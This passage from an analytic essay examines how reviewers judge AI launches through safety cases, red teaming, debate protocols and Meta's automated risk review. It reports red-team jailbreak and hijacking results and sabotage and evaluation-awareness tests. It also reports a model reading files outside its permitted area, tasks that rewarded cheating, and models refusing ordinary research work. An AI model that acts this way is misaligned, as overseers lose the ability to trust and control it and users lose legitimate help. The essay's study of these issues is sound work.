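Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" in the same speech. He proposed making them short, writing them in-house and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would stop assuming from the start that the equipment was safe. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, as Haddon-Cave (2009) noted with approval in *Nimrod Review*. Its aviation regulator still uses the old name. AI laboratories generally write their own cases already, so the most useful part of his advice for them is perhaps the role for operators, such as the staff who answer monitoring alerts at night.

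Kelly's reply offers more support for the view that reviewers must be experts. He warned that companies often have people who can write a safety case but lack people who can find the flaws in one. Without a good critic to test a case, nobody can tell whether it is strong or weak. A non-specialist with a list of questions would have done much better than QinetiQ, but she could not have adequately tested every argument in the Nimrod safety case.

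Safety engineers have made similar criticisms of AI safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers mostly write safety cases for the point of deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and testers then confirm that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues think too many AI safety cases rest on the developer not finding a problem at the end. They also cite a published example that claims a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and presents evidence for this without explaining how the evidence supports it.

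In their example, the overall claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two dangers to this claim: the system might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or it might pretend to share its developers' aims. For each danger, they ask for evidence of controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A team that works this way can still change the design when the argument fails. Otherwise, the result is what Kelly called an "apologetic safety case", in which the writers admit that something doesn't quite work and then explain why that is all right. Timing was also a weakness of Anthropic's sabotage report, which took six months to write. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and the report followed in the autumn, so the builders were proving their case for a model that customers already had.

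The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the safety case format itself does harm. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he predicts that companies told to produce safety cases will produce bad ones, and that their employees will become less likely to look for evidence of risk. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes his concern about putting researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He would rather companies publish a risk report that gathers evidence on both sides and discusses the biggest problems. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing paper safety, and that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk from the start.

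The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Greenblatt thinks a risk report could plausibly include a safety case for others to criticise, and that companies should admit when they can no longer make a convincing one. Bowman gives a different reason for Anthropic's choice of the term "risk report", which is that in other industries a safety case implies a rigour, based on decades of accident statistics, that AI developers can't yet offer. Greenblatt is right about the psychology, and I think most safety engineers would agree, since his point is much the same as Haddon-Cave's complaint about self-fulfilling prophecies.

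A harder disagreement is over what happens when the builders can't prove their case. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt argued in January 2025 that companies would struggle to make such cases for very capable systems if they had only a few years. They would have to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate, and he expected known methods to provide too little evidence. If the burden of proof is taken literally, such a system should stay switched off, but Greenblatt doubts that a missing or poor safety case would be enough to make anyone do that. Existing cases are not yet strong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings" in a Google DeepMind case about scheming.

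AI also threatens an older reason for trusting safety cases. Writing a good one used to require people who understood the system, so the document was itself some evidence that such people existed. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that this no longer follows when an AI can produce a coherent case that no human has thought through. They propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise her view when new evidence arrives. She would also list what she does not understand and state whether each gap matters. They devised such tests for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, but have not yet tried them on a real decision-maker.

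## The view that reviewers can test what they do not understand

A reviewer who can't judge the builders' argument can still try to break the system. Suppose the builders have written thirty pages on why their chatbot will never reveal one customer's data to another, and the reviewer gets it to do so in an afternoon. Her example proves that the argument contains an error, even if she can't find it. Supporters of red teaming think this kind of testing suits a reviewer who couldn't win an argument with the builders about theory.

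One example can disprove a claim that a failure never happens, but not a claim that it is rare. The bank's builders claimed that loan officers would miss an important fact in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and a single bad summary is compatible with that. Red teams search for failures deliberately, so they are good at showing that a failure can happen but poor at showing how often it will.

Attackers also need different knowledge from builders. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from the AI red team Microsoft set up in 2018, reports that basic techniques often work as well as mathematical attacks on a model, and sometimes better. Mathematical attacks usually require full access to the model, which criminals seldom have. A former fraud investigator with no training in machine learning may therefore think of a realistic misuse that the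 engineers had not considered.

### One exercise, step by step

Suppose the bank's red team gets two weeks with the system that summarises loan applications. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing a harm first and working backwards, rather than starting with a list of known attacks, because the findings are then more likely to matter in real life. The team chooses this harm: a dishonest applicant gets the model to leave a large debt out of the summary, and the bank lends to someone who can't repay.

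The team consists of two security engineers who have never approved a loan, so they recruit a fraud investigator and two experienced loan officers. The investigator knows which debts people hide and can stop the engineers from spending a week on a trick that no applicant would try. Before testing, they agree on what counts as a failure and how much risk the bank will accept, so that the builders can't decide afterwards that the failures were minor. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the questions to settle in advance.

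Over the next week the team submits 600 doctored applications, and in 9 of them the summary omits the debt. The loan officers grade each failure separately, from 0 (no effect on the decision) to 3 (the bank would probably approve a loan it should refuse). An AI grader would be cheaper. Microsoft's team uses AI graders for simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but finds them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. It has brought in subject experts to judge material that neither its staff nor an AI could evaluate.

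The report gives the builders what they need to reproduce the 9 failures. It also states how many attempts the team made and what the team didn't try. The number of attempts matters because a language model can answer the same request differently each time, and a failure on the first try is more worrying than one failure in 500 tries.

The builders then add a filter, and the team repeats its 9 attacks. The filter stops them all, but this proves little because the builders knew about those attacks when they designed it. The team tries 200 new variations and gets 3 more omissions. It also submits 300 honest applications and finds that the filter has removed a co-signer's details from 6 of the summaries. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a fix can create new risks, and Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair.

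Old findings are useful for later models too. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and human red teaming.

### What the builders still have to supply

The bank's team needed only the finished product, but a team that tests for weapons risks also needs the model without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test both versions. A tester who has only the finished product may mistake a refusal for inability, and so miss a danger that appears when someone gets around the refusals or steals the model. Testing only the unguarded version shows what the model can do, but not whether the safeguards work.

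OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what the company has given outside testers, including early versions of models and versions with fewer safeguards. Some testers could also read the model's written reasoning, which may reveal that the model is doing badly on purpose. An internal red team needs the same access, all of which the developers control.

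The builders also know how the system's settings work. Gray Swan, a security company that attacks models for Anthropic, had labelled some results for Claude 5 models "without thinking", meaning without extended reasoning before each answer. The models had been reasoning all along, because Anthropic had changed a default so that reasoning stayed on unless the tester explicitly turned it off. The mislabelled results went into earlier system cards, the reports that a laboratory publishes with each new model. Gray Swan was competent at attacking models, but it made a mistake that someone on the development team might have spotted at once.

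Few organisations outside the large AI laboratories can run the biggest tests. For example, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous a criminal could make the model by training it further. OpenAI ran that experiment itself and asked outside experts to review the method and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response. But the experts were judging OpenAI's evidence rather than testing the model themselves, and that requires the kind of expertise that testing was supposed to make unnecessary.

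### What red teams have found

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. In one, a model that usually refused typed requests for illegal content often complied when the request came through an image. In another, the team showed that a language model with weak safeguards could run a telephone scam from start to finish. A video-processing product had an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. Any competent security tester might have found this flaw without knowing anything about AI.

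AI labs now do a lot of this before each release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports targeted red teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology, along with feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives more detail about the experts and their scores.

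For that exercise, Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemistry to develop catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had almost no refusals. The specialists rated the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4. Because there were so few experts and they disagreed so much, the scores are better treated as informed opinions than as measurements.

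The exercise also showed why the choice of testers matters. The model gave optimistic plans and confident figures that turned out to be guesses, but readily corrected them when challenged. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors. A tester without that knowledge might report a plan as dangerous when it would never work.

The evidence is less clear on how specialised the experts have to be. In a related exercise, five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, although the specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not mentioned.

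### Clean results and weak attackers

A red team that finds no failures can estimate a limit on the failure rate, but the system may still fail often in use. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 tests, that chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.3%. After 1,000 clean tests, a reviewer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000, but a product with a million uses a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an attacker will look for cases the testers missed.

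A model could also misbehave on purpose, but too rarely for a test to catch. To check whether its models could do this, Anthropic told them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. No model took the action even once in 4,000 tries unless the instructions supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for creating one. That is reassuring about these models, but a more capable one might find a procedure for itself.

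Clean results also depend on how good the attacker is. Gray Swan tested whether an automated attacker could hijack Anthropic's models during coding work, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It then built a stronger attacker and repeated the test. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason and had no extra protection against hijacking:

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
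|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |

A reviewer who saw only the first column would have thought Opus 5 much safer than Fable 5.1, but the second column reverses the order. Anthropic fairly points out that Gray Swan had trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage a real attacker wouldn't have. The high numbers therefore don't predict what real attackers would achieve, but they do show that the low numbers were weak evidence of safety.

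The stronger attacker also showed that a safeguard against hacking requests had made the system easier to hijack, which a test of the model alone would have missed. When Fable 5.1's safeguards detect a request related to hacking, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in the second test succeeded against the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking.

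Weak testing can make a model look less capable as well as more secure. Anthropic measured whether Mythos 5.1 could complete a harmful side task while another AI watched for suspicious behaviour. With extended reasoning switched off, the model succeeded in about 22% of attempts, and Anthropic attributes much of the result to an automated search for better instructions. A team that tried only one reasonable set of instructions would probably have reported a lower figure.

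Anthropic made a similar mistake with the computer tasks used to train its models. Staff had checked the tasks for ways to cheat, but they had used older models that couldn't find some of them. The company later found that about half of the tasks rewarded cheating or made it easy, and it withdrew those tasks from future training until it could improve them.

### When the model can recognise a test

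Unlike a credit model, a language model may be able to detect when someone is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is a serious problem for anyone testing a system from outside, because the test might only measure how the model behaves in tests.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether models would sabotage safety research. The institute tested GPT-5 and three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In a simulation, each model worked as a research assistant inside an AI laboratory and received tasks such as preparing data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. Every task offered chances to do bad work on purpose. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the type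 of work, whether the model was helping to change itself, and whether it worked alone or with a simulated user.

They also tested the simulation. They took records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and ran the same kinds of task through the simulation. Then they showed the Anthropic models one real record and one simulated one, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so the simulation was convincing for these tasks. But the models could reliably pick out the sabotage scenarios, because the work in them was unusually sensitive.

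Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but staff checked a sample and judged every one a false alarm. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see GPT-5's reasoning, so this is very weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test. Both newer Anthropic models often refused the work openly, and Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help a researcher format some text for the study.

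The models sometimes suspected a test, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss the result, since many went on to do the task as if it were real. Souly and colleagues also argue that if real work includes equally sensitive tasks, a model will suspect a test there too, and will presumably behave the same way. Their argument is weaker for a model that sabotages only when it is confident of success, since such a model would have produced the same clean result. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter account of the work, proposes searching harder for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

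Newer models have not made this easier. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Counting such mentions probably underestimates how often models recognise tests. For its September system card, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. During a long simulated conversation with a lonely user, an early version of Mythos 5.1 behaved well and never mentioned graders, but the translations included the phrase "reward-model scoring example". In other cases the tool indicated that the model had recognised a scenario as fake and still taken a forbidden action. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

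### A real check or a show of one

Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies. They warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them much. The goals were often as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. Testers with little time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, so harder ones could go untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of what the testers found.

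That was in 2024, and the comparison relied on public documents, so the companies may have done better work in private. They publish more now. For example, according to Anthropic's September system card, one outside group spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. The group never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it succeeded with help from a weaker model.

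Readers still mostly see what the companies allow. OpenAI's outside testers sign confidentiality agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish about its unreleased models. OpenAI says it checks for confidential information and factual errors and never makes payment depend on the results. These terms are reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but they also let OpenAI decide whether a damaging report about its own models is published.

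Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that companies start red teaming too late. Military red teams challenged a plan's assumptions, while AI red teams mostly attack a finished model. The three want red teams to begin by asking whether a problem needs AI, and to continue until the company retires the system. Before the bank bought a model to write summaries, someone might have asked whether loan officers needed them.

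Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft agree with part of this. They recommend attacking the whole product and not just the model, and they don't claim that red teaming can prove a system safe. They aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Supporters can also point to repairs. The developers of the video product updated the faulty component and isolated it from the network. An outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its permitted area in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its records, found that an earlier model had done the same, and closed the gap. Anthropic rated the incident as minor but admitted that its internal evaluations had missed it.

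These cases are hard to call theatre because they led to fixes. Majumdar and colleagues accept that companies needn't address every risk a red team finds, but they call the work "merely a performative exercise" unless someone tracks the findings, makes repairs and checks them. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. That is sensible because the product teams know the code, but even an excellent attack achieves little if a product manager is free to ignore the report.

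## The view that AI can help a weaker overseer judge a stronger one

A reviewer who can't redo the developers' work or break their system can still listen to someone who disagrees with them. Suppose one expert tells her that a model is safe to launch and another, who seems just as qualified, says it isn't. She can't check most of what either says. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a novice in this position can have good reasons to trust one expert over the other.

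Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: the arguments they make, how many other experts agree with each of them, what third parties think of their competence (including their degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Several of these don't help much in a launch review. The builders usually have the better credentials, and nobody has much of a track record with a new kind of model. The builders' interest in launching is a reason to discount what they say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The number of experts who agree can also mislead. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement provides no further evidence that he is right. Agreement among five copies of the same AI model similarly provides almost no further evidence.

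Goldman divided the statements in experts' arguments into esoteric ones, which a novice can't check, and exoteric ones, which she can. For most people, "the classifier generalises well to unseen attacks" is esoteric and "someone switched the classifier off on March 3" is exoteric. Experts' arguments contain many esoteric statements, but a novice can still notice when one expert has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman thought this was some sign of greater expertise. He trusted quick and smooth answers much less, because well-coached witnesses give them too. Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right, so a reviewer should probably ignore their style.

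Some AI researchers have therefore tried to design debates in which AI models start with a claim the judge can't check and end with one she can.

### Debate

The best-known design is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one model can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

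Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first model points out that her passport won't arrive in time. The other replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt certain after any of these statements and been wrong, so even if she feels ready to decide, the debate continues until one model has nothing left to say that it expects to change her mind. A model that switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through loses, because Bali was still a good enough objection to Alaska.

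The proposal depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as a question to settle by experiment in each setting, and a later section covers those experiments. They meant debate mainly as a way to train models. Developers would run many debates and reward the winners, which should teach the models to answer honestly if the claim is true. The trained models could then answer questions without debating. A company that holds a single debate about a launch is using debate differently, possibly with models that never had this training.

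### One false step in a thousand

Debate can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose an AI model, the proponent, has calculated how much a bank should expect to lose on 1,000 loans. It added each loan's expected loss to a running total, one loan at a time, and got about $600,000. A second model, the opponent, has found that one of the 1,000 steps is wrong. The judge can check a step but doesn't have time to check them all.

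She asks the proponent for its total after loan 500. The opponent accepts that figure, so the error must come later. She asks for the total after loan 750, and the opponent rejects the answer, which puts the error between loans 501 and 750. Every round halves the part in dispute, from 1,000 steps to 500, then 250, and after ten rounds a single step is left because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That step is loan 731, where the proponent's total rose from $438,150 to $438,210. The loan is for $20,000, with a 5% risk of default, and the bank expects to lose 60% of the money if the borrower defaults. The expected loss is $20,000 × 0.05 × 0.6, or $600, but the proponent added $60, so the opponent wins.

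If every step took ten minutes to check, the judge would need about four working weeks to check them all, but in the debate she checks only one. An argument with a million steps would take only twenty rounds. The proponent can't avoid losing by giving a false subtotal, since that only moves the error into the other half. An opponent that objects to a correct calculation also loses, because the judge ends up checking a correct step.

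Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about which questions a judge can settle. Their judge works in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the power is three, for example, a question twice as long takes at most about eight times the work. With optimal play by both sides, such a judge can decide any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe. One example is who wins from a given position in Go, if the game has a limit on the number of turns. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

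∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The proponent can open with a statement x₀, answer any reply x₁ from the opponent with a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge H accepts. Similarly, a beginner at Go can't tell whether a master's move is good, but can count the score if two masters play the game out.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible statement. The judge is an algorithm that never gets tired or becomes biased against one side, and the theorem allows a different judge for each problem. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical training methods to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that a judge's weakness doesn't rule out good judgments in principle, but it doesn't show that a bank employee can make them.

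### Critics and weak teachers

A simpler kind of help is a critic, a model that reads an answer and lists what is wrong with it. This is roughly a debate that ends after the first reply. The human no longer has to find the flaws, but she has to decide which of the listed ones are real, and nobody answers the critic for her. Suppose a model reads the builders' 30-page safety argument and returns 40 objections, of which 8 are sound. A reviewer who can't tell which ones are sound may send all 40 to the builders, who will spend a week answering them and take the next list less seriously. Irving and colleagues let the debate continue past the first reply because a criticism can have a flaw too subtle for the human to notice, and so can a criticism of that criticism.

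Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor's labels, some of them mistaken, to train a stronger model. It doesn't help the human judge a particular answer. Developers hope the stronger model will learn the task the supervisor had in mind without copying the mistakes. The bank's reviewer might mark 5,000 loan summaries as complete or incomplete and get 500 of them wrong. If her errors are random, a strong model has a good chance of learning what a complete summary looks like and becoming more accurate than she is. But if she always forgets to look for a co-signer's debts, the model may learn to ignore them too.

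A reviewer using a critic checks each objection, but in weak-to-strong training she has to provide labels that are mostly right, with no pattern to their errors, and then trust the trained model on cases she couldn't have judged herself. Weak-to-strong training is therefore more useful for building a reviewing tool than for settling an argument about a launch. If she later doubts one of the tool's verdicts, she needs a debate, a critic or an expert to investigate it.

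### When nobody can find the flaw

The opponent in the loan example always knew which half of the calculation contained the error. Without that knowledge the method fails.

Suppose a debate is about a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. The proponent falsely claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible divisors up to the square root into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor. The opponent can run a fast, standard test that shows the number isn't prime, so it knows that one of the 100 claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the divisor, and no publicly known method can find it in a well-chosen number of this size. If the rules require the opponent to name the false claim, it can only guess, and it will be right about once in 100 debates. The proponent may not know where the divisor is either.

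Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In this example, the judge could run the fast test herself and ignore the debate, but a safety argument usually has no such test. A clever engineer may be fairly sure that a case built from 300 small claims contains an error but be unable to find it. This can happen even when the builders are honest. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments also arose naturally in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

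An earlier answer, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), gives rules under which the side arguing for the truth can win even with limited computing time. But the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that a human could judge, and halving had made most of that writing unnecessary. For a large piece of software, they would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

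Prover-estimator debate keeps the short exchange but changes who has to find the flaw. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator only has to give each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one and says whether the probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

In the prime number example, the estimator could give each of the 100 ranges a 99% chance of containing no divisor, which is fair if the divisor is equally likely to be in any of them. The prover now has to find a range where 99% is wrong. It loses because it doesn't know where the divisor is and so can't find such a range reliably, whereas under the earlier rules this ignorance protected its false argument.

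Under the new rules, a prover can be right about every claim and still fail to convince anyone. Suppose a conclusion needs all 100 of its supporting claims, and the estimator thinks each is 99% likely. If the claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the conclusion needed only 90 of the 100, the chance of it holding would be well over 99.9%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't have a large effect on the conclusion. An honest prover can always win with a stable argument whose parts are solvable. An honest estimator can win on average against a false argument, stable or not, with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

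An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version includes the correction. The theorem still assumes that human judgments about the small claims at the end are correct. The main results also apply only to questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that someone could check with the help of such judgments. The question of whether a model will behave well for the next two years does not obviously meet this condition.

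Reviewers could use the idea without the mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it to reviewing code, where people often can't see a bug but can guess which parts are likely to have one and ask for more tests there. The programmer then has to supply enough overlapping tests to show that the code probably works, even if a few of the tests prove little. As in the view that builders must prove their case, doubt counts against the builders, but here the reviewer has to say how much she doubts each claim. The builders can see from her numbers where more evidence would help most.

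### A launch review is not a debate between equals

The two models in a debate have similar abilities, are given the same question and argue for opposite answers. In a launch review, however, the builders have had months with the system and the reviewer has had two weeks. She may also be the judge, or advise the executive who is, which leaves nobody to argue against the builders. She may then have to find an opponent herself, and an AI model is an obvious candidate because it can read thousands of pages of training records overnight and keep questioning a single claim long after a colleague would have stopped out of politeness.

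This would probably work best for code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a large change to a program. The opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the proponent traces through the function to defend it. The debaters narrow the dispute to one call to a software library, and then to whether the company's live system runs the version that the documentation describes. The judge can look up the version number without having read the program.

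The judge could settle that dispute because somebody could show her the answer. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. If the builders trained away an odd behaviour and left it out of their report, an AI opponent that has read only the report can ask about it but can't refute a false denial. To do that, it needs access to the training records, just as a human reviewer does.

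The scoring rules don't transfer well to people either. In a debate, a model that changes its answer loses, which makes sense when training it to give its best answer first. A company would be foolish to punish builders for admitting a mistake during a review, since it wants the mistake fixed. It could still borrow the rule that makes halving work by having the builders commit to their intermediate claims in writing before the opponent chooses which to attack. Otherwise they can change their argument whenever someone finds a weak point.

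An AI laboratory also has to decide which model should argue against the developers. Its strongest model may be the one under review, and would be a poor critic if it is hiding something. An older model or a competitor's would be less compromised, but it may not be good enough to find the flaw, and different models can share the same errors. Laboratories already use AI reviewers without a perfect answer to this problem, and Claude has reviewed one of Anthropic's own risk reports.

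### Automated risk review at Meta

Meta has handed a large part of its product risk reviews to AI. These reviews assess, for example, whether a new feature could violate users' privacy or harm children. In 2025 the company planned to automate up to 90% of them, according to internal documents that Allyn and Bond described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025).

Previously, human assessors had to approve a feature before it could go out to billions of users. Under the plan, the product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team would decide whether to ask for a human review.

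This is almost the opposite of a debate, because the AI system's only evidence comes from the builders. If they leave a problem out of the questionnaire, no opponent will bring it up. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He added that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Meta evaluates product teams on how fast they launch.

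Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people, areas that are hard to describe as low-risk. In June 2025 Rob Sherman, who works on privacy compliance and AI policy at Meta, described a more limited role for an internal tool. According to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*, he wrote that it flagged legal and policy requirements and took no part in decisions about risk.

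The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports that Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025. Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Meta can't remove the reviewers entirely because a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, requires certain risk positions and practices. The settlement binds the company until 2039, according to CPO Magazine.

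By March 2026 the system was central to Meta's reviews, which number in the tens of thousands a year. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026) wrote that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy. If the experts check every case, Meta has moved a long way back from the 2025 plan, but his wording would also fit experts who check only a sample. The system now scans product proposals and looks for gaps in code during development. This improves on a questionnaire because the code may reveal something the team didn't mention. Protti called the new process faster and more accurate, but he gave no figures for how many risks it misses or how often experts overrule it.

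Meta has published figures for a related task, reviewing changes to its software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes RADAR, which gives each change a risk score, has a language model review it and runs further checks before accepting it. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted over 331,000. Programmers later reversed these changes a third as often as changes outside the system, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth of the rate for those other changes. But RADAR selects changes that already look safe, so they should cause fewer problems even if the AI review adds nothing. To measure the review's effect, Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results.

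Other numbers from Meta look worse, but they don't isolate the effect of automated review either. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose 40%. Changes to Meta's internal code rose 220% in a year. If the two figures cover the same period, incidents per change fell by more than half, although users would still have faced more incidents in total.

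*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its newer AI content moderation systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting against violations and find 10% more violations. Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that the change has been "a mess". A similar comparison would be harder to make for risk review, because reviewers judge whole products and mistakes can take months to show. Meta could still give a few hundred old proposals with known problems to both the AI system and its remaining experts, and count the problems each one misses.

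## The view that authority matters more than knowledge

Some people think the usual problem with internal review is that reviewers lack authority. Reviewers, in this view, often know enough to see that something is wrong, or at least to want a delay, but nobody has to answer their questions and objecting may damage their careers. Under Meta's 2025 plan, for example, product teams could decide whether a person would review their project, so an expert couldn't object if nobody asked her.

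A reviewer who has two weeks and a report by the developers might notice that two test scores are inconsistent and suspect that the developers have trained away some odd behaviour. If she can demand the training records and delay the launch until they arrive, she may find out in an afternoon whether she is right. A better engineer without that power could only argue the case by email.

### Formal and real authority

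The person with the right to make a decision doesn't always control it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. For example, top executives can reject any project a division proposes, but they often approve what they receive.

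In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate are looking for a project. Each may or may not find out what the possible projects are worth, and the two don't want quite the same thing. If the boss finds out, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, she approves whatever he proposes, because it is probably worth something to her and a project that she picked blindly could be a disaster. Her expected profit, before counting the cost of her effort, is

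E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where E is the chance that she finds out, e is the chance that he does, B is the profit from her favourite project, and α is the share of that profit she can expect from his favourite. If E is 20% and e is 80%, she makes the choice in 20% of cases and he makes it in 64%. In the remaining 16% neither knows anything and nothing happens. She could overrule him every time, but he has most of the real authority.

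A boss with many subordinates has less time to investigate each proposal, so she approves more of them unchecked. She also investigates less when a decision is urgent, because she loses sales by waiting. Aghion and Tirole say that company directors and the outside members of a thesis jury usually have to approve what they receive if they get involved only once the documents arrive. A review body that first hears about a model two weeks before its launch is in much the same position.

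### A veto over 100 launches

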